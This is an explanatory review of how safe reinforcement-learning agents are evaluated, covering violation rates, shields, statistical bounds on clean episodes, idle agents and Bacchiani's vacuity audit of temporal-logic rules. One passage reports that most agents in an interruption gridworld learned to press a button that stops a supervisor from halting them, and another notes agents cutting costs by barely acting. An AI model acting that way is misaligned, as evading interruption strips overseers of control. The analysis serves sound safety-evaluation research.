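Guo and colleagues report violations separately from the success rate, which doesn't distinguish unsafe failures from harmless ones. They arrange the letters or zones randomly in both training and testing, and vary the instructions in the test. The table shows violation rates for familiar kinds of instructions, longer unfamiliar ones, and tasks that the agent has to keep repeating without ever entering certain cells or zones.

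| Method and environment | Familiar instructions | Unfamiliar instructions | Repeating tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL, letter grid | 7% | 10% | 56% |
| DeepLTL, letter grid | 3% | 3% | 37% |
| GenZ-LTL, letter grid | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GCRL-LTL, moving robot | 9% | 11% | 46% |
| DeepLTL, moving robot | 9% | 13% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL, moving robot | 1% | 1% | 4% |

For these methods, unfamiliar instructions affect the violation rate much less than longer episodes do. Part of the increase in longer episodes would occur even if the agent were just as safe at each step. An agent with a 0.4% risk of a violation at each step breaks the rule in about 3% of 7-step episodes but in 26% of 75-step episodes. A low violation rate on short grid episodes can therefore be misleading if the real task is long. GenZ-LTL, the only method here that models the safety rule explicitly, has the lowest violation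 rate in every row and column, so its advantage carried over from the grid to the robot.

Guo and colleagues also made the robot harder to control, replaced distance readings with camera images, limited the agent's view to part of the grid, and made the zones move. Violations rose and success fell with each change. Results from a small, fully visible board may therefore not hold in harder environments.

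Safety mechanisms can still help on unfamiliar layouts. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a safety layer for simulated driving. The layer reduced the collision rate from 14.8% to 1.9% on the main road layout, from 11.8% to 0.3% on a held-out highway and from 6.2% to 0.5% at a held-out intersection. The paper calls this a stress test and doesn't claim that the layer would work everywhere.

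None of these benchmarks tests the agents from Visual Grid World on a larger visual task. A natural place to test them would be *HASARD*, a benchmark that Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built on the video game *Doom*. They criticise earlier safety benchmarks for relying on simple two-dimensional problems that test only rudimentary abilities. Their agents see the world in first person, through 160-by-120-pixel images with a 90-degree field of view, and each episode lasts up to 2,100 steps.

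"Volcanic Venture", one of the six *HASARD* scenarios, has a similar aim to a lava grid. The agent collects items on platforms and incurs a cost for standing on lava. But it has to judge distances and jump between platforms, so it can make a mistake some time before the resulting accident, as in CoinRun. It also has to remember what is outside its view.

All six scenarios have three levels of difficulty, and the higher levels add new features. In "Armament Burden", for instance, the agent carries weapons back to a starting zone. The first level shows the whole map, the second adds obstacles that block the view, and the third adds acid pits and worthless items that weigh the agent down. Researchers could test one method on a lava grid and then on each level to see where it stops behaving safely, which they could not learn from a single comparison between a grid and a complex game.

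## What does a count of zero violations prove?

By itself, a count of zero violations proves only that the agent broke no rule in the episodes counted. An agent that never moves gets a count of zero, and a reckless agent may get one too if the test is short or the unsafe cells are off its path. To rule out these cases, an evaluator needs other measures, statistics and a close look at the layouts.

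### One experiment, several winners

The usual measures are the total number of violations in training, the average per test episode, the share of episodes with any violation, and the reward. They can put the same agents in a different order. He and colleagues published these averages for the version of Cliff Driver in which the car repeats its previous action 10% of the time:

| Agent | Reward per test episode | Violations per test episode | Violations in all of training |
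|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.76 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Simulator-based shield | 10.50 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Latent shield | 8.57 | 0 | 58.2 |

The last column shows that the simulator-based shield prevented almost three quarters of the accidents during learning. Someone who saw only the first two columns would conclude that the shields are useless here.

The safety rule in Visual Grid World applies to a whole episode, so the share of episodes with any violation is the measure closest to the formula. He and colleagues don't report it, but their averages narrow it down. If the average count is m and the standard deviation between episodes is s, the share of episodes with a violation is at least

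m² / (m² + s²)

The share equals this minimum when every violating episode has the same number of violations. It also can't exceed m, because a violating episode has at least one violation. Assuming that the published standard deviations describe the spread between test episodes, as their size suggests, the fixed layout gives these ranges:

| Agent | Average violations (standard deviation) | Share of episodes with a violation |
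|---|---|---|
| Latent shield | 0.30 (0.76) | 13–30% |
| No shield | 2.25 (1.60) | 66–100% |
| Constrained (CPO) | 13.43 (19.25) | 33–100% |

The constrained agent averages six times as many violations as the unshielded one, but it may have broken the rule in half as many episodes. This pattern would arise if the agent mostly stood still on safe cells but sometimes got stuck on a red one.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the two parts of such an average separately. Its violation rate is the share of training episodes that exceed the safety limit, and its violation magnitude is the average excess in those episodes. When the limit is zero, their product is the average count per episode. An average of 0.30 could mean one violation in each of 30% of episodes or three in each of 10%.

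Measures that combine safety with the task can change the ranking again. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test agents whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. Four agents each ran for 10,000 episodes on a simulated navigation task, and an episode counted as a safety failure if its total safety cost exceeded 100. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms without a safety limit, and their Lagrangian versions add one.

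| Agent | Task failures | Safety failures | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

PPO and TRPO perform best on the task. The Lagrangian agents are practically tied on safety alone, and only the combined measure separates them clearly. That measure counts running out of time the same as causing an accident, so it should appear alongside the separate rates.

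### Equal amounts of training

The number of violations during training also depends on how long the agent trained. On the generated layouts of Visual Grid World, the constrained agent had 22% more violations than the unshielded agent (18,705 against 15,309), but it also trained for twice as many steps.

Halving the constrained agent's total of 18,705 accidents would make it look better than the unshielded agent. But agents tend to have more accidents early on, so more than half of them probably happened in the first half of training. If more than 82% did, the constrained agent was worse than the unshielded one. The published table doesn't have enough detail to tell. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing every agent's total at the same number of steps.

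*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends comparing agents by steps of interaction instead of episodes. This matters a lot if lava ends the episode. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent that dies after two moves takes 2,000 steps and dies 1,000 times, while an agent that follows an eight-move safe path takes 8,000 steps. If the first agent also ran for 8,000 steps, it would die 4,000 times.

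Other training settings have to match too. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests a method that uses an image-and-text model to adjust the rewards of simulated vehicles. On a race track, 8.0% of the method's episodes were catastrophes, meaning the cost exceeded four times the limit. A baseline with matching settings had 2.5%, while one with different settings and seeds had 18.3%. The method therefore looks harmful or helpful depending on the baseline. The matched baseline had only two training runs, and Tetteh and Fleming sensibly draw no conclusion about safety from either comparison.

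### The agent that stands still

An agent that starts on a safe cell of Visual Grid World and never moves has no violations, the same as the simulator-based shield and fewer than the latent shield. But it loses 10 points at each of 500 steps, for a total reward of −5,000.

An agent that paces between two safe cells is just as safe and loses only 500 points. A two-line script that learns nothing therefore beats the constrained agent, a published baseline, on all three of the benchmark's measures. Evaluators should include both idle agents in the results table so that readers can see which trained agents do better.

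Trained agents sometimes drift towards this behaviour. In the race-track experiment, agents did not complete even one of the route's seven stages in any of the 1,000 test episodes. Those with low costs had mostly just driven less. Across six groups of agents, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.978, although two of the groups account for much of it.

The same method looked more successful in dense simulated traffic, where it reduced catastrophes from 31.6% of episodes to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that less active driving may explain part of the improvement.

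*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without violating any constraint. An idle agent can't do well on this "safe goal count". Visual Grid World has many targets instead of one goal, so the nearest equivalent would be the number of targets the agent collects in episodes without a violation. Such a count still doesn't distinguish harmless failures from accidents, which is why Kenton and colleagues counted the two separately.

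### A hundred clean episodes

Suppose an agent breaks the rule in a share p of all episodes. If the episodes are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean episodes, the bound is about 3%. In other words, an agent that breaks the rule in 3% of episodes would still pass a 100-episode test about one time in twenty. Ruling out rare violations takes many more episodes:

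| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Above 0.01% | 29,956 |

One violating episode in 100 raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%. GS and colleagues use the general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works for any number of failures. They accept an agent only if the bound is at most 5%. On one task, an agent failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes, but they rejected it because its bound, corrected for the number of noise settings they tested, was 5.1%.

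In these formulas, n is the number of episodes, not steps. A hundred clean episodes of Visual Grid World contain 50,000 clean steps, but those steps aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a board will probably misread it for the whole episode. The bound also doesn't limit the number of violations in an episode. If 3% of episodes had a violation at all 500 steps, the average would be 15 violations per episode, and a 100-episode test could still include none of those episodes. Ruling out this extreme case requires an assumption about the episodes that contain violations.

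The episodes also have to be independent, so GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for each one. If the board, the start and the targets never change, and neither movement nor the policy involves chance, then 100 episodes are one episode repeated 100 times. Running ten episodes on each of ten generated layouts can cause a milder version of this problem. If the layout largely determines whether the agent fails, the evaluator has closer to 10 independent tests than 100, and the bound is closer to 26% than 3%.

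The simulator-based shield in Visual Grid World ensures zero violations by design, unless the code has a bug. This guarantee is much stronger than any feasible number of test episodes could give, but it requires an exact simulator and a board where a safe move always exists.

### Five clean agents

The bound for 100 episodes applies to one trained agent. To recommend the training method, a researcher needs to know how often a new training run would produce an unsafe agent, and the sample size for that estimate is the number of runs. If five runs all produce perfectly safe agents, up to 45% of new runs could still produce unsafe ones, since at that rate five runs would all produce safe agents about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

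*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains 50 copies of each agent and estimates the chance that a new copy will reach the second phase of a task. Even when none of the 50 does, the 95% interval for that chance extends to 7.1%. GS and colleagues trained only one copy for each algorithm on each task, so their 10,000 episodes are good evidence about those particular agents but weak evidence about the algorithms.

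Many researchers calculate intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from their results, with replacement, and recording how much the average varies. This method fails when violations are rare. If all five copies had zero violations, every draw contains only zeros, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow even for ordinary scores. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms on 14 environments, with about 334,000 runs for each algorithm and environment pair, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew 1,000 small datasets of each size and checked how often the 95% intervals missed those values. When all environments were weighted equally, the intervals became reliable only with at least 50 to 100 seeds. Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers commonly use one, three or five.

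Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds because their intervals narrowed only slowly beyond five. This is a reasonable compromise when training takes a lot of compute, but a narrow interval can still miss the true value.

Researchers should resample whole training runs, however many seeds they use, as Tetteh and Fleming do for their catastrophe rates. All the episodes from one run share that agent's flaws, so ten runs with 50 episodes each are not 500 independent tests of a method.

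### Ten violations on average

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example of 100 episodes in which 90 have no cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each, for an average of 10. An agent with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average, but it breaks a "never" rule in ten times as many episodes and never has a very bad one.

Adding the standard deviation doesn't help much. In the example it is 30, so a reader who takes "10 ± 30" as a typical range gets −20 to 40. That range includes negative costs, which are impossible, and excludes every bad episode.

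Tetteh and Fleming therefore also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in this example. They tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In a further test on a box-pushing task, one agent's average cost was 20, under the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. The published ratio of the two is 10.2, but it can't exceed 10 when costs are never negative, so the excess must come from rounding. A ratio of 10 means practically all of the cost came from the worst tenth.

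These figures are rough because each training run contributes only its ten worst episodes and most results come from three runs. Some simulated running robots kept even their worst episodes within the limit.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* is a good model for fuller reporting. It tests ten trained copies of each agent for 1,000 episodes each and reports the share of safe episodes, the largest violation in any episode and the safety rate of the worst copy. It also gives the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the copies, with a 95% interval. The worst copy's result matters more for safety, because the interquartile mean of the violations would be zero even if two of the ten copies were unsafe and the rest had no violations.

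*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends publishing intervals and the distribution of scores instead of single averages. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests plotting individual runs and using tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains most trained agents, whereas a confidence interval covers only their average.

With five copies, the simplest solution is to print all five results. For example, violation averages of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.5 have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Listing the five averages takes hardly more space than giving the mean and standard deviation, and it shows that all the violations came from one copy.

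### Satisfying a rule that never applied

Better statistics don't help if the test never puts the agent in the situation the rule covers. In September 2026, Bacchiani proposed an audit for this problem. It takes an agent that satisfies its formula and checks whether a particular clause made any difference.

The main example uses FrozenLake with this formula:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

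The last clause applies only if the agent enters the "act" cell, after which it must visit the "reset" cell. Two eight-move paths reach the goal without touching a hole. One goes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but the path that avoids "act" satisfies the last clause vacuously, meaning only because the clause's condition never arises.

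To detect it, Bacchiani asks whether the path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The agent could then satisfy the last clause only by never entering "act", so the formula becomes

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

| | Path through "act" | Path around "act" |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 8 | 8 |
| Original formula | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Formula with "reset" impossible | Broken | Satisfied |
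| Did the visit to "reset" matter? | Yes | No |

The vacuity score is the share of an agent's successful episodes in which the clause made no difference. An agent that always goes around "act" scores 1, one that always goes through it scores 0, and one that does each half the time scores 0.5. An agent that never satisfies the formula has no score.

A high vacuity score may be due to the environment. If no successful route passed through "act", every successful agent would score 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates an *environmental floor*, the lowest vacuity score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the path through "act" is just as good as the vacuous one. An agent that scores 1 there took the vacuous path even though it had an alternative.

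If an agent always goes around "act", its record gives no evidence that it would go to "reset" if it ended up on "act", for example after a slip. Going around "act" is still acceptable, and if the cell is dangerous, it may be exactly what the designer wants.

Bacchiani trained 50 copies with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a sparse reward given only at the end if the formula holds, and a shaped reward that adds a bonus for progress towards satisfying it. Bacchiani then compared each copy's vacuity score with those of other agents that had similar success and task reward. The sparse reward raised scores by 0.24 on average (95% interval 0.15 to 0.33), and the shaped reward lowered them by 0.17 (0.06 to 0.27). The task reward made no clear difference. The choice of reward therefore affected whether agents exercised the clause, even when their success and task reward were similar.

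### Where the clean records came from

In OfficeWorld, an agent delivers coffee and mail and must avoid cells with decorations. Agents trained with each of the three rewards avoided these cells, including those trained with the task reward, which doesn't depend on the formula. The map has a detour around the decorations that adds no steps, so the agents' lack of violations is due to the layout and isn't evidence that they learned the rule.

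A taxi task had a similar result. The formula requires the taxi to visit a maintenance point after a warning, but every trained agent avoided the situation that triggers the warning, so none ever had to make the visit.

On other grids, whether the agent learned to satisfy the formula depended on the reward. The table shows how many trained copies satisfied it with certainty.

| Task | Task reward | Sparse formula reward | Shaped reward |
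|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Coloured regions with a moving enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Chance can't explain the result on the bomb grid. Zero successes in 28 runs give an upper bound of about 10% on the true success rate, and 28 successes in 28 runs give a lower bound of about 90%. Unequal training can't explain the result either, because the rewards that failed got more training. Bacchiani gave the task reward up to a million episodes and the sparse reward up to two million, while the shaped reward needed at most 3,000.

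However, the formula requires the agent to visit all the colours as well as not stand on bombs for too long, so an agent that never visits them all fails even if it never touches a bomb. "0 of 28" therefore doesn't mean that 28 agents stood on bombs for too long. Like the combined failure rate, a satisfaction rate needs a separate violation count.

The interruption grid, another of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, shows the opposite problem. A supervisor sometimes stops the agent before it reaches the goal, and the agent can prevent this by pressing a button. The formula requires the agent to reach the goal without pressing the button. With the task reward, 47 of 50 copies of the agent learned to press the button. With either of the other rewards, none did, but they satisfied the formula in only half of their episodes. Half is the best possible rate because an interrupted agent can't reach the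 goal, so the failures don't mean that these agents disobeyed.

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause and training again can fail to show whether the clause matters. If some policy always satisfies the full formula, it also satisfies the formula without the clause, so it earns the highest possible formula reward in both cases. Any difference between the two trained agents may then only reflect which of several equally good policies each one learned.

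A valid test of whether training on a formula changes behaviour needs two objectives that no single policy can satisfy. Bacchiani rewarded one group of agents for visiting "act" and another for avoiding it, and all 50 agents in each group learned their group's objective. This shows that training on a formula can change behaviour, although removing a clause is often a poor way to measure the effect.

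All these experiments use small grids and tabular learners, which store a separate value for every situation instead of a neural network. This makes exact calculations possible, but the results may not carry over to agents that learn from images. The evidence that the reward changes vacuity comes from one FrozenLake map, although Bacchiani repeated the test with another learning algorithm and other settings. On a larger task, an evaluator could estimate the vacuity score from sampled episodes, but would have to approximate the floor.

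### Layouts that put the rule to the test

Bacchiani's test works for clauses of the form "if this happens, do that", but not for a plain ban such as G ¬red. The equivalent step for a ban would be to assume that the agent is always on red, and then no episode could satisfy the formula. By this test, the clause would have mattered in every episode without a violation, even on a board with no red cells.

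For a plain ban, the OfficeWorld result suggests that a better check is whether the agent had anything to gain by breaking the rule. Evaluators should report violations separately for layouts where the shortest path is unsafe and layouts where it is safe. A layout with several shortest paths belongs in the unsafe group only if all of them cross an unsafe cell. The recorded path lengths identify these layouts.

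Suppose three agents each play 300 generated layouts, one episode per layout, and the shortest path is unsafe on 100 of the layouts. The table shows how many episodes had a violation.

| Agent | Shortest path safe (200 layouts) | Shortest path unsafe (100 layouts) | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Agent A's record gives an upper bound on its violation rate of 1% over all layouts, but 3% on those where staying safe required a detour. Agents B and C have the same total number of violations, probably for different reasons. B breaks the rule only where this shortens its route, so it may have learned that a shorter route is worth the penalty. C breaks it about equally often whether or not safety requires a detour, which suggests that it has trouble recognising red cells or controlling its moves. A larger penalty might fix B but would probably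 do little for C.

In Visual Grid World, an agent collects many targets in each episode, so one board can include both kinds of trip. The evaluator would have to classify each trip from one target to the next. Trips within an episode aren't independent, so any confidence interval should still treat the episode or the layout as the unit.

A control agent trained on the same layouts without any penalty for red cells would make the results easier to interpret. If it also stays off the red cells, the layouts don't test the rule, and a count of zero for the safety method doesn't show that the method prevented any violations.
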